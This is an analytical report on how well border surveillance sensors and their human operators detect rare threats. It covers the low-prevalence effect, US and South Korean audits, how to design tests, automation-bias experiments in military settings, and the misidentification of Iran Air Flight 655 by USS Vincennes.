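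Most experiments use targets far more common than border threats, which make up 0.05% of objects in the border example. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) examined rarer targets, using data from a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage. The data covered 20 million bags and 78 types of forbidden item, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013). Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of the 30 types that appeared in less than 0.15%.

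The players overlooked the particular items they seldom saw even though half the bags in the game contained something forbidden, so they had not simply stopped expecting to find anything. Similarly, an operator who catches people on foot every night might still overlook the first paraglider. The 27% is not an estimate for soldiers or border police, because the players had nothing at stake and some rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

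*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to distinguish targets from other objects stayed about the same, but they demanded much more evidence before reporting one. This moved them along the same ROC curve, towards fewer false alarms and more misses. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

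The true shift may be smaller. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a pattern that can arise when journals favour striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons reported enough data to include, and few of the experiments tested targets rarer than 1%.

The shift toward reluctance to report was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, probably because they were repeatedly told they were correct that nothing was there. Border operators often never learn what caused an alert, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate their reluctance to report.

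Without feedback, people can also broaden a category as examples of it become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted ambiguous objects one at a time. As one category became rarer, they began to include objects they would previously have left out. An operator judging whether someone near the fence is behaving suspiciously could likewise start flagging harmless people, such as shepherds, in a quiet month. This effect has not appeared reliably when people search a picture for a target.

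Because software chooses what operators examine, threats in the example make up 2.3% of the alerts they see, compared with 0.05% of all objects. That is much better for the operator, but still within the range where people miss many targets. If operators dismissed 30% of the real alerts, as in the 2005 experiment, the combined detection rate would be 0.95 × 0.7 = 66.5%. The sector would then miss five threats every three days instead of one every four days.

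### Audits of working systems

For *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005), the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) examined what happened to every alert over five days in three sectors on each border. The sensors were mainly buried seismic and magnetic devices that could not tell people from animals, so the results do not show how well current software classifies objects.

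| | Border with Mexico | Border with Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor alerts | 29,710 | 2,077 |
| Average time between alerts in one sector | 44 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Alerts that led to an apprehension | 252 | 5 |
| Alerts whose cause nobody established | 62% | 7% |
| Illegal crossings among the explained alerts | about 8% | under 2% |

The Border Patrol used the same kinds of sensor on the Canadian and Mexican borders, but an alert was several times more likely to be real on the Mexican border. The most likely reason is the higher base rate, since far more people crossed there, although terrain and sensor settings may also have contributed.

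The 8% estimate depends on the unexplained alerts being real as often as the explained ones. If all the unexplained alerts were false, about 3% of alerts on the Mexican border were real. If they were all crossings, the share was about 65%. DHS OIG thought that few of them were crossings. But alerts went unexplained because the dispatcher could not pass them on in time, no agent was free or the agent arrived too late. These problems are all more likely on a busy night, when more people may be crossing, so the true share could be above 8%.

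On the Mexican border, 57% of observations through remote cameras led to an apprehension. The auditors warn against comparing this rate with that of the sensors, because staff recorded a camera observation only after seeing something questionable. The cameras could not detect movement or turn automatically towards a sensor that had gone off. At one site, a single employee handled the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras, using three keyboards to steer the cameras.

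The auditors could not calculate a detection rate. That requires the number of people who tried to cross and the number who succeeded, and Border Patrol officials said this information was not easy to obtain. Sectors also recorded outcomes differently. One labelled 10,252 alerts "unidentified" and 3 "not available", while another labelled 7,503 "not available" and none "unidentified". No sector official reported analysing how accurate the alerts were.

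South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff studied their own front-line sensors from February to June 2020. Yang reports that a company's outpost had a false alarm every four and a half minutes on average, or 320 a day, and that a bird landing or a strong wind could cause one. The Joint Chiefs did the study to justify buying a replacement, so they had a reason to emphasise faults. Even if the true number were a third lower, each outpost would still have had more than 200 a day.

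Later US audits mostly describe a lack of measurement. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, criticised the Border Patrol for not assessing what its surveillance technology achieved, according to TechRadar's *US border surveillance towers face significant operational failures*. The same article puts spending on surveillance towers over two decades at nearly $6 billion. In 2021 the DHS inspector general found that Customs and Border Protection was "not well-equipped to assess its technology effectiveness", according to Nextgov's *Customs and Border Protection Behind on Deploying Border Surveillance Tech* (2021).

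When GAO examined the Canadian border in 2019, the Border Patrol had no measures of how well it secured the stretches between official crossings. In February 2026, GAO reported that the Border Patrol had drafted objectives but still had to develop and use the measures. The staffing rate for the specialists who monitor surveillance equipment there also fell between 2019 and 2024, which would leave fewer people to check each alert.

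The claims for Elbit's Frontier and South Korea's new thermal cameras don't include error rates. Experience with a related product, AI wildfire sensors, shows why buyers should want them. The Department of Homeland Security spent nearly $3 million on the sensors, and in April 2026 its inspector general concluded that they had failed to detect fires consistently or alert responders in time, according to Kassis in *U.S. Federal Audit Finds AI Wildfire Sensors Failed to Reliably Detect Fires*. Like intrusions, wildfires are rare events that a sensor has to detect outdoors in changing weather.

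### Designing a sound test

To measure how often a system detects threats, testers have to stage intrusions, using people and drones that record their own positions. Relying on real threats would be slow, since 200 would take 40 days to arrive at five a day, and nobody would know about the ones the system missed. More trials give a more precise estimate. If the system detects 19 of 20 staged intruders, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. If it detects 190 of 200, the range narrows to about 91% to 98%.

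Measuring the false alarm rate takes a large amount of ordinary traffic. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, testers must see about 6,000 harmless objects pass without a single false alarm. The example sector has that many in a day, but the calculation assumes that the objects are independent, and they are not. One gale can shake every bush in the sector, so testing 10,000 objects on a calm day provides little evidence about the rate on a windy one. The test has to run on the terrain where the system will be used, in every season. Some of the critics Yang cites want the same for the South Korean equipment.

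Someone also has to establish what caused each alert, or a large share of them will remain unexplained, as on the Mexican border. Patrols or a separate camera team can do this if the testers set aside enough of them. They should also examine a random sample of objects that raised no alert.

An average error rate can hide the errors that matter most. A false alarm rate of 2% might mean that the software flags 2% of birds and 2% of farm workers, or that it flags 0.5% of 9,000 birds and 16% of 995 farm workers. In the second case, patrols would spend most of their time stopping farm workers. Testers should report a separate rate for each type of object. For intruders, they should also report a rate for each way of moving, because a system that detects nearly everyone who walks may miss most people who crawl.

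Each software update needs another test, even if the maker describes it as an improvement. In the bell-curve model, raising the threshold enough to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 1% also lowers the detection rate from 95% to 91.5%. The maker could then advertise half as many false alarms, even though the system would miss 70% more threats. The force should set the pass marks for both rates before the first trial, so that it cannot relax them after a failure as the South Korean military did.

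Finally, the test has to include the operators, because the error rates of the software alone and of people alone do not show how the two perform together. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, note that when software for finding cancers in mammograms is wrong, the people using it miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched an image themselves before seeing the software's marks. A trial should therefore use the real screen, the real procedure and a normal night shift's workload. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, similarly recommend testing military systems in realistic simulations that include time pressure.

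Real threats are rare at airports, so airports test screeners by having X-ray machines insert images of guns or explosives into pictures of passengers' bags. The machine records whether the screener notices, then reveals that the image was a test. A border force could test its operators by inserting recorded footage of intruders into its surveillance video.

However, inserting targets changes the behaviour being measured. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and feedback, the students found more of the other Ts, without a significant rise in false alarms. In a further experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the added displays.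 A unit that tests its operators with inserted walkers may therefore underestimate how often they miss drones, and how often they will miss walkers once the insertions stop.

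## How operators respond to a machine's classification

In 1992, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues tested how pilots in a flight simulator responded to an engine fire. Some of the pilots used an electronic checklist that recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. The cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, but 75% of these pilots shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). This suggests that about a quarter of the pilots would have made the mistake without the electronic checklist.

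Mosier, Linda Skitka and others later defined automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). They divided the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. In 2004, the engineer Mary Cummings applied the idea to time-critical military systems, citing Patriot missile batteries that had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. She described an operator who accepts the computer's answer and then "disregards or does not search for contradictory information".

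Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two mistakes that Cummings's definition covers. In weak automation bias, the operator never looks at the evidence that contradicts the machine. In strong automation bias, the operator looks at it and follows the machine anyway. In the border river example, the first operator would jam the goose without opening the thermal image, and the second would jam it after seeing the wings. Both kinds require evidence that the operator could realistically have used, so Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it bias if someone with ten seconds and no image made the same wrong decision.

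### Why people follow wrong advice

The oldest explanation for why operators accept a machine's labels without checking them is that checking takes work and usually only confirms the label. If each check takes a minute and the software is wrong once in 20 labels, an operator who checks everything finds a mistake about every 20 minutes. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the operator finds one about every 17 hours, and few people keep checking for that long.

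In an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated computer system. In simple cases, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

Divided attention makes automation bias worse. US auditors found one employee handling a radio, sensor alerts and 32 cameras, which left little time to question any of them. The review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* reports that automation bias tends to increase with workload. But people with only one task also show it, for example when they read heart traces alongside a computer's interpretation. Giving operators fewer screens would therefore probably reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

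In a 2025 study that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 advised estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the software's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

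A third cause is learned trust. Operators who have seen a system succeed for months have good reason to expect it to succeed again. Research reviewed in 2016 found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. More accurate software gives operators less practice in catching mistakes because it makes fewer of them.

People can also trust a machine before they have any experience of it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which participants decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Of those who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated after receiving advice to do so that was labelled as AI-generated. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

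Professional experience does not reliably keep people from trusting a machine too much. Wrong advice from software made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, although the less experienced followed it more often. In a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, the more experienced pilots made more omission errors.

The fourth proposed cause is diffused responsibility. People who share a task sometimes do less because they expect someone else to catch the mistakes. An operator may rely on the software to catch them, as they would on a colleague, while the commander relies on the operator. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* therefore examines organisations as well as users and technical design.

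Fear of blame can lead operators to follow a machine they do not trust. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many doubted that software could predict whether a defendant would reoffend, but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since the user is not deceived about the software. A border officer who wrongly dismisses a red label has more to explain than one who followed it. Experiments with volunteers mostly leave out this pressure because the volunteers' careers do not depend on their answers.

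### Answering alerts and trusting silence

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the system raises an alert, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when it doesn't. An operator can show a lot of one and little of the other. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) tested the distinction with people who steered a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems. The study builds on earlier evidence that false alarms reduce compliance while misses reduce reliance.

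That pattern remained when *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) made misses and false alarms equally noticeable. False alarms are usually more noticeable, so people in other studies might simply have reacted to the error they noticed. The 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the aid prone to false alarms.

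The participants' stated trust fell by similar amounts with both aids, so a questionnaire would have shown a similar loss of trust in people who were behaving in opposite ways. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, similarly found that Army aviators' self-reported trust was not enough to predict how they used the automation in a simulator. Surveying operators about trust would tell a border force little about whether they answer alerts or watch the ordinary video.

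Military detection software is usually biased towards false alarms, as Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) note in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of software that looks for mines in sonar images. In the earlier example sector, too, false alarms far outnumber misses. Alarm fatigue would probably make its operators slow to answer alerts, but they would still trust that nothing is crossing the border when there are no alerts. They could then dismiss an alert about a real drone and fail to see the man wading across in the rain.

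A stricter alert threshold should make operators answer alerts more readily. It should also make them watch the video more closely because the software now misses more threats, but only if they find out about the misses. An experimenter can make a miss obvious in a laboratory, but operators at a border may never learn that someone got across. They may therefore keep relying on the software even after it has become much less reliable.

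### The combined error of software and operator

Suppose the software misclassifies a share e of all objects. The operator corrects a share c of its mistakes but also overrides a share w of its correct answers. The error rate of the two together is

team error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first part is the machine's mistakes that the operator lets through, and the second is the mistakes the operator adds. The table applies the formula to 1,000 objects with e = 5%, so the software alone makes 50 mistakes.

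| Operator | Machine errors corrected (c) | Right answers overridden (w) | Machine errors left | Errors added | Team error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 2% | 10 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Over-reliant | 30% | 0.5% | 35 | 5 | 4.0% |
| Distrustful | 90% | 10% | 5 | 95 | 10% |

The over-reliant operator misses most of the machine's mistakes but still lowers the error rate. The distrustful operator catches nearly all of them but doubles the error rate, because correct classifications outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 and wrongly overriding even a small share of the correct ones adds more errors than the corrections remove.

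The operator reduces errors only if ec is larger than (1 − e)w. With e at 5%, w has to be less than a nineteenth of c. With e at 1%, it has to be less than a ninety-ninth, and the careful operator in the table would raise the error rate from 1% to 2.2%. A procedure that worked well with old software can therefore add errors after an upgrade makes the software more accurate, even if the operators behave as before.

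In practice, c and w tend to rise and fall together, because an operator who becomes suspicious of the software overrides more of its correct labels as well as more of its wrong ones. Overriding 10% of the labels at random would raise the team's error rate from 5% to 14%. To correct more wrong labels without overriding more correct ones, the operator needs evidence that the software lacked or misread, such as a clear picture of the wings.

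The table probably overstates how well a careful operator would perform. According to *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a person with an aid usually performs at a level between the person alone and the aid alone. When the aid is better than the person, it typically improves the person's performance, but not to the level of the aid alone.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equal, so an operator in the example sector who dismissed every alert would have a very low team error on the alerts but would stop nobody. A unit should calculate c and w separately for cases with and without an alert, then weight the mistakes by how serious they are. It should also multiply by volume, because if software lets a unit process ten times as many objects, the same error rate produces ten times as many mistakes. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) makes a similar distinction in targeting, between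 how decision-support systems shape human responses and how they increase the scale and speed of attacks.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined who changes their mind after receiving advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft with part of the picture hidden.

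In eight of the nine conditions, participants received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right. In the ninth condition, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

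Participants changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. A random half of the recommendations were wrong, so about half contradicted the participant's first answer, regardless of how skilled the participant was. If nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, participants changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn then compared people with different levels of background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted chance of changing their answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

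The top of that curve is based on very few people. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, and about three-quarters scored below 0.32 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. The 16% figure is therefore mostly a statistical model's prediction for people of a kind the survey barely included. The difference between 20% and 25% is based on more data, but it is too small to guide the choice of operators.

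Skill also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got all five practice aircraft wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The most accurate group also took the algorithm's testing into account, changing about 20% of their answers when it was well tested and 16% when it was still in testing.

A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, or 53%, and guessing would have given 50%. Many participants could barely do the task, so accepting someone else's opinion was unlikely to make their answers much worse. A narrower analysis of the AI trials covered only changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people with low practice scores, about half of these changes were improvements for those with little AI background, and nearly 70% for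 those with a lot. These percentages are better evidence of how sound people's judgement was than the overall rate of switching.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment with Laura Resnick Samotin at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. It measures automation bias using only the easier trials with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough to work out the right answer.

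The civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these trials and the cadets in 3.9%. A second analysis, which adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI, gave 18.2% and 8.3%. The two analyses seem to differ mainly in which trials they count. The first found 143 switches in 1,592 trials for the civilians and 20 in 516 for the cadets, and those totals are about what one would expect for all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. If half the advice was wrong, the unadjusted rates are 18% and 8% of the trials with wrong advice. The larger figures are therefore the better estimate of how often people follow wrong advice.

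Even these rates include trials in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and so had no correct answer to give up. If people were as accurate in these trials as during practice, the civilians gave up about 35% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets about 10%. The gap between the groups could be wider than in the published figures.

Part of the explanation may be that the cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right against 52% for the civilians. Unlike someone who is guessing, a person who has recognised the tail has a good reason to ignore wrong advice. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill.

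The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians lived in nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets attended an American academy and took it in 2025. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. Fewer than half the invited cadets completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft does not depend on the year. This is reasonable for the first answer but less so for the reaction to AI advice. They suggest that West Point's training explains the result but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its students, so the difference may have existed before any training.

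One finding does suggest sound judgement rather than mere stubbornness. The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The civilians' rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (These rates are about half those in the paper's own summary tables, and the paper does not explain why, but the contrast between the groups is clear.)

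Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, in 45.1% of trials for civilians and 44.4% for cadets. They conclude that aversion was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias. The counts make this doubtful. The 45.1% represents 718 trials, but if half the advice was correct, civilians received correct advice in only about 800 trials and would have had to reject it in nearly 90% of them. The figure probably includes every trial in which the participant kept the same answer, even if that answer already agreed with the advice.

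A rough correction removes the trials in which the first answer was probably right. That leaves about 300 real rejections out of 380 opportunities for the civilians, or 80%, and about 30 out of 60 for the cadets, or 50%. On this estimate the cadets were less averse to the AI as well as less biased towards it, which Kahn and colleagues had predicted before changing their minds because of their own figure. The correction is shaky because it assumes that accuracy did not fall under time pressure, and it implies that the civilians accepted wrong advice more readily than right advice, which would be odd. Even so, the published 45% cannot show that aversion was the same in both groups.

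The experiment could not measure omission errors, because the cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It therefore does not show how they would have behaved if the system had given no advice.

### Simulated drone strikes

People deferred to the machine much more often in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The first had 135 participants in a laboratory and the second 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could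 kill children.

The robot's opinions were random. It presented itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it was only guessing.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed after it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

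When the robot agreed, almost all participants kept their answer. Across cases where the robot agreed and cases where it disagreed, their final accuracy in the laboratory averaged about 63%, nine percentage points lower than they achieved alone.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed with them and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. The second figure is more relevant to a border post, where operators receive advice as text and symbols.

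The robot's agreement also raised participants' confidence by 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its opinions were random. A commander who asks an operator "are you sure?" may therefore hear the software's opinion repeated with more conviction. Initial confidence offered some protection, since participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started at about 66 points, compared with about 49 for those who gave way.

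These participants had little way to check the robot's answers and could not discover that it was unreliable, because the symbol had vanished and nobody told them which answers had been right. On average, the online group rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If those ratings had been accurate, changing their answers would have been sensible. But they had assumed the robot was that competent without evidence, which fits the idea that people trust a machine because of its reputation better than the idea that they defer to it to save effort.

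Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military target identification, and they call for tests with trained personnel. Their participants had to rely on memory, whereas a border operator can usually look at the image again. But if the image shows only one warm pixel, a second look may help no more than memory did.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The largest of the military experiments found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion in two experiments, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Aversion decreased when the system explained its recommendations.

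A reader's comment under Schneier's post says both experiments compared AI with human analysts. If so, "aversion" here means that soldiers preferred a human analyst's recommendation to the software's, which is different from rejecting correct advice. The strikes were invented, so there are no recorded outcomes to compare with the soldiers' decisions, and a soldier who refuses a strike that endangers many civilians may be right whoever proposed it. A decrease in aversion is therefore an improvement only if the recommendations deserve more trust.

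Research published by the Australian Army Research Centre found that people may give no weight to an AI system's data. The researchers recorded how participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations, instead of only asking for their opinions. The result challenges a common assumption that advice always has some influence. The pilot study had left room for confounding factors, so the Centre ran a follow-up with tighter controls, comparing decisions to shoot or hold fire with and without AI that interprets images.

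In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, some participants received advice from a robot and others from a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its authority, and none described following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people may not know or admit how much advice has influenced them, and Holbrook's participants would probably not have said they followed blindly either.

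The evidence on serving US officers is also about attitudes. Paul Lushenko's 2025 study was a conjoint experiment, a survey in which respondents judge descriptions whose features vary at random. Kahn and colleagues summarise it, together with an earlier study of cadets, as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". This indicates which systems officers would accept, but it does not provide a value for c or w, because respondents in such a survey have no wrong classifications to correct.

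### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Horowitz and Kahn mostly counted changed answers, Kahn and colleagues counted changes to a wrong answer, and the Israeli study apparently compared attitudes to two kinds of adviser. The same person could show automation bias on one measure and seem averse to the machine on another.

The participants also had different evidence. The cadets could see the aircraft's features and gave up perhaps a tenth of their correct answers, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol and reversed more than half of theirs. But difficulty can increase or reduce dependence on the aid, as *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains. A hard task can make people depend on the aid more, even when they would do better without it. It can also cause the aid to make more visible errors, and people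 then depend on it less.

That second effect requires feedback, which neither the aircraft trials nor the drone simulations gave after the practice rounds. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people tend to expect automation to be perfect and often underestimate an aid that makes some mistakes. A new operator at a border post might therefore trust the software too much in the first week, then too little after a run of false alerts caused by geese. An experiment in only one of these periods would give an accurate result for that period but miss the change in trust.

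The type of decision probably matters as well. Participants seem readier to accept a computer's classification of an object than its recommendation on whether to kill someone. Even Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". At a border, an operator could therefore question a recommendation to shoot carefully but accept the label "drone" on which it depends.

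Most of these laboratory machines were also far less reliable than any system an army would knowingly buy. The advice in the aircraft and drone-strike experiments was no better than chance. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* estimates that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable may be worse than none. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* reports an experiment with an aid closer to a usable system, which was right 80% of the time. When the aid was wrong, people were less accurate and slower, which suggests that some of them noticed a conflict before they answered. A classifier that is right 99% of the time gives operators far fewer conflicts to notice, and a dozen trials cannot reproduce the habits they would form over a year of using it.

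Reports from real operations are inconclusive. Press accounts of the war in Gaza described Israeli analysts approving targets from an AI system called Lavender after only seconds of review. Kahn and colleagues think the early versions of this story are probably incorrect and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept. Jovchevski and colleagues give the reports more credence, but argue that analysts without time to check a target cannot show automation bias, and that the fault lies with whoever set the pace. In both accounts, the analysts' superiors made the decisive choices, and none of these experiments examined decisions at that level.

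## Cases in which an object was misidentified or an alarm was dismissed

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded its sensor data on tape, so investigators could compare the equipment's second-by-second measurements with what the crew said they had seen.

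### What Aegis recorded on USS Vincennes

The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that fighters also used. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. The ship's radar detected the airliner 87 km away. Seven minutes later the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. He had known about the aircraft for about four of those minutes and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

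The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but not that it identified the aircraft as civilian. CSET writes in its study of automation bias that the system did both, repeating a common claim that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and the crew ignored it.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports and recollections |
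|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, as well as Mode III |
| Altitude at missile launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | Mostly 6,000 to 8,000 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | About 450 knots |
| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 fighter |

Aegis measured the climb correctly but did not identify the aircraft. Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that the system was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft being tracked". The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft had also sent Mode III codes while following airline routes.

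Crew members entered the labels on the screens. One entered the track as "unknown, assumed enemy" when the aircraft left the coast, and another later tagged it "F-14" on the large displays in front of the captain. Those displays therefore showed a crew member's guess attached to a computer-drawn symbol.

Rear Adm. William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Crowe was less sure. He argued that without the F-14 report, the track would have stayed "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

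### An IFF reply from the wrong place

The F-14 label began with an IFF reading of Mode II, code 1100, which the ship's identification supervisor saw on a separate IFF control box. Mode II is a military mode, and US intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. The airliner could not have sent it, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

The box accepted replies only from a chosen range, which did not change as the selected track moved. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. At around 300 knots, the airliner flew about 14 km in that time, but the box still accepted replies only from near the airport. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the sea surface. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, although nobody could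 confirm the source.

This was an association error, like the one a tracker makes when it pairs a radar return with the wrong track. The main Aegis computers had made the association correctly and held only Mode III for the airliner. After the F-14 report, the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III. This reply should have raised doubts about the report, but it could not prove the report wrong, since a fighter could also have sent Mode III.

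The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In the month before, US ships in the Gulf had radioed challenges to 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and two were airliners. Airliners were common in the area, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic control centre in one week that July. But crews rarely needed to challenge them, so nearly all the suspicious aircraft they had dealt with were military.

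One officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. By then the crew had told their superiors that an F-14 was approaching.

### The altitude that was not on the large display

Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 28 km away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that it was descending, although it was still climbing and the small text display at his own console showed the correct altitude.

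Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have read out the distance, which was falling, and been misheard as giving the altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers himself. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously changes the data to fit it. These explanations are compatible, since someone who expects a diving fighter is less likely to notice that a falling number is the distance and not the altitude.

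The large displays showed an aircraft's position, course, speed and label but could not show its altitude in real time, so an aircraft climbing away from an airport looked the same as one diving towards the ship. To check the report, the officer advising Captain Rogers on air threats had to read the small text display in front of him. He did not, and passed the report to Rogers as fact. He told investigators that he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

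Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. Gen. George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined the decision. Both relied on the same testimony, and no recording could show who was right, because Aegis did not save the data from its large displays or the actions at the captain's console.

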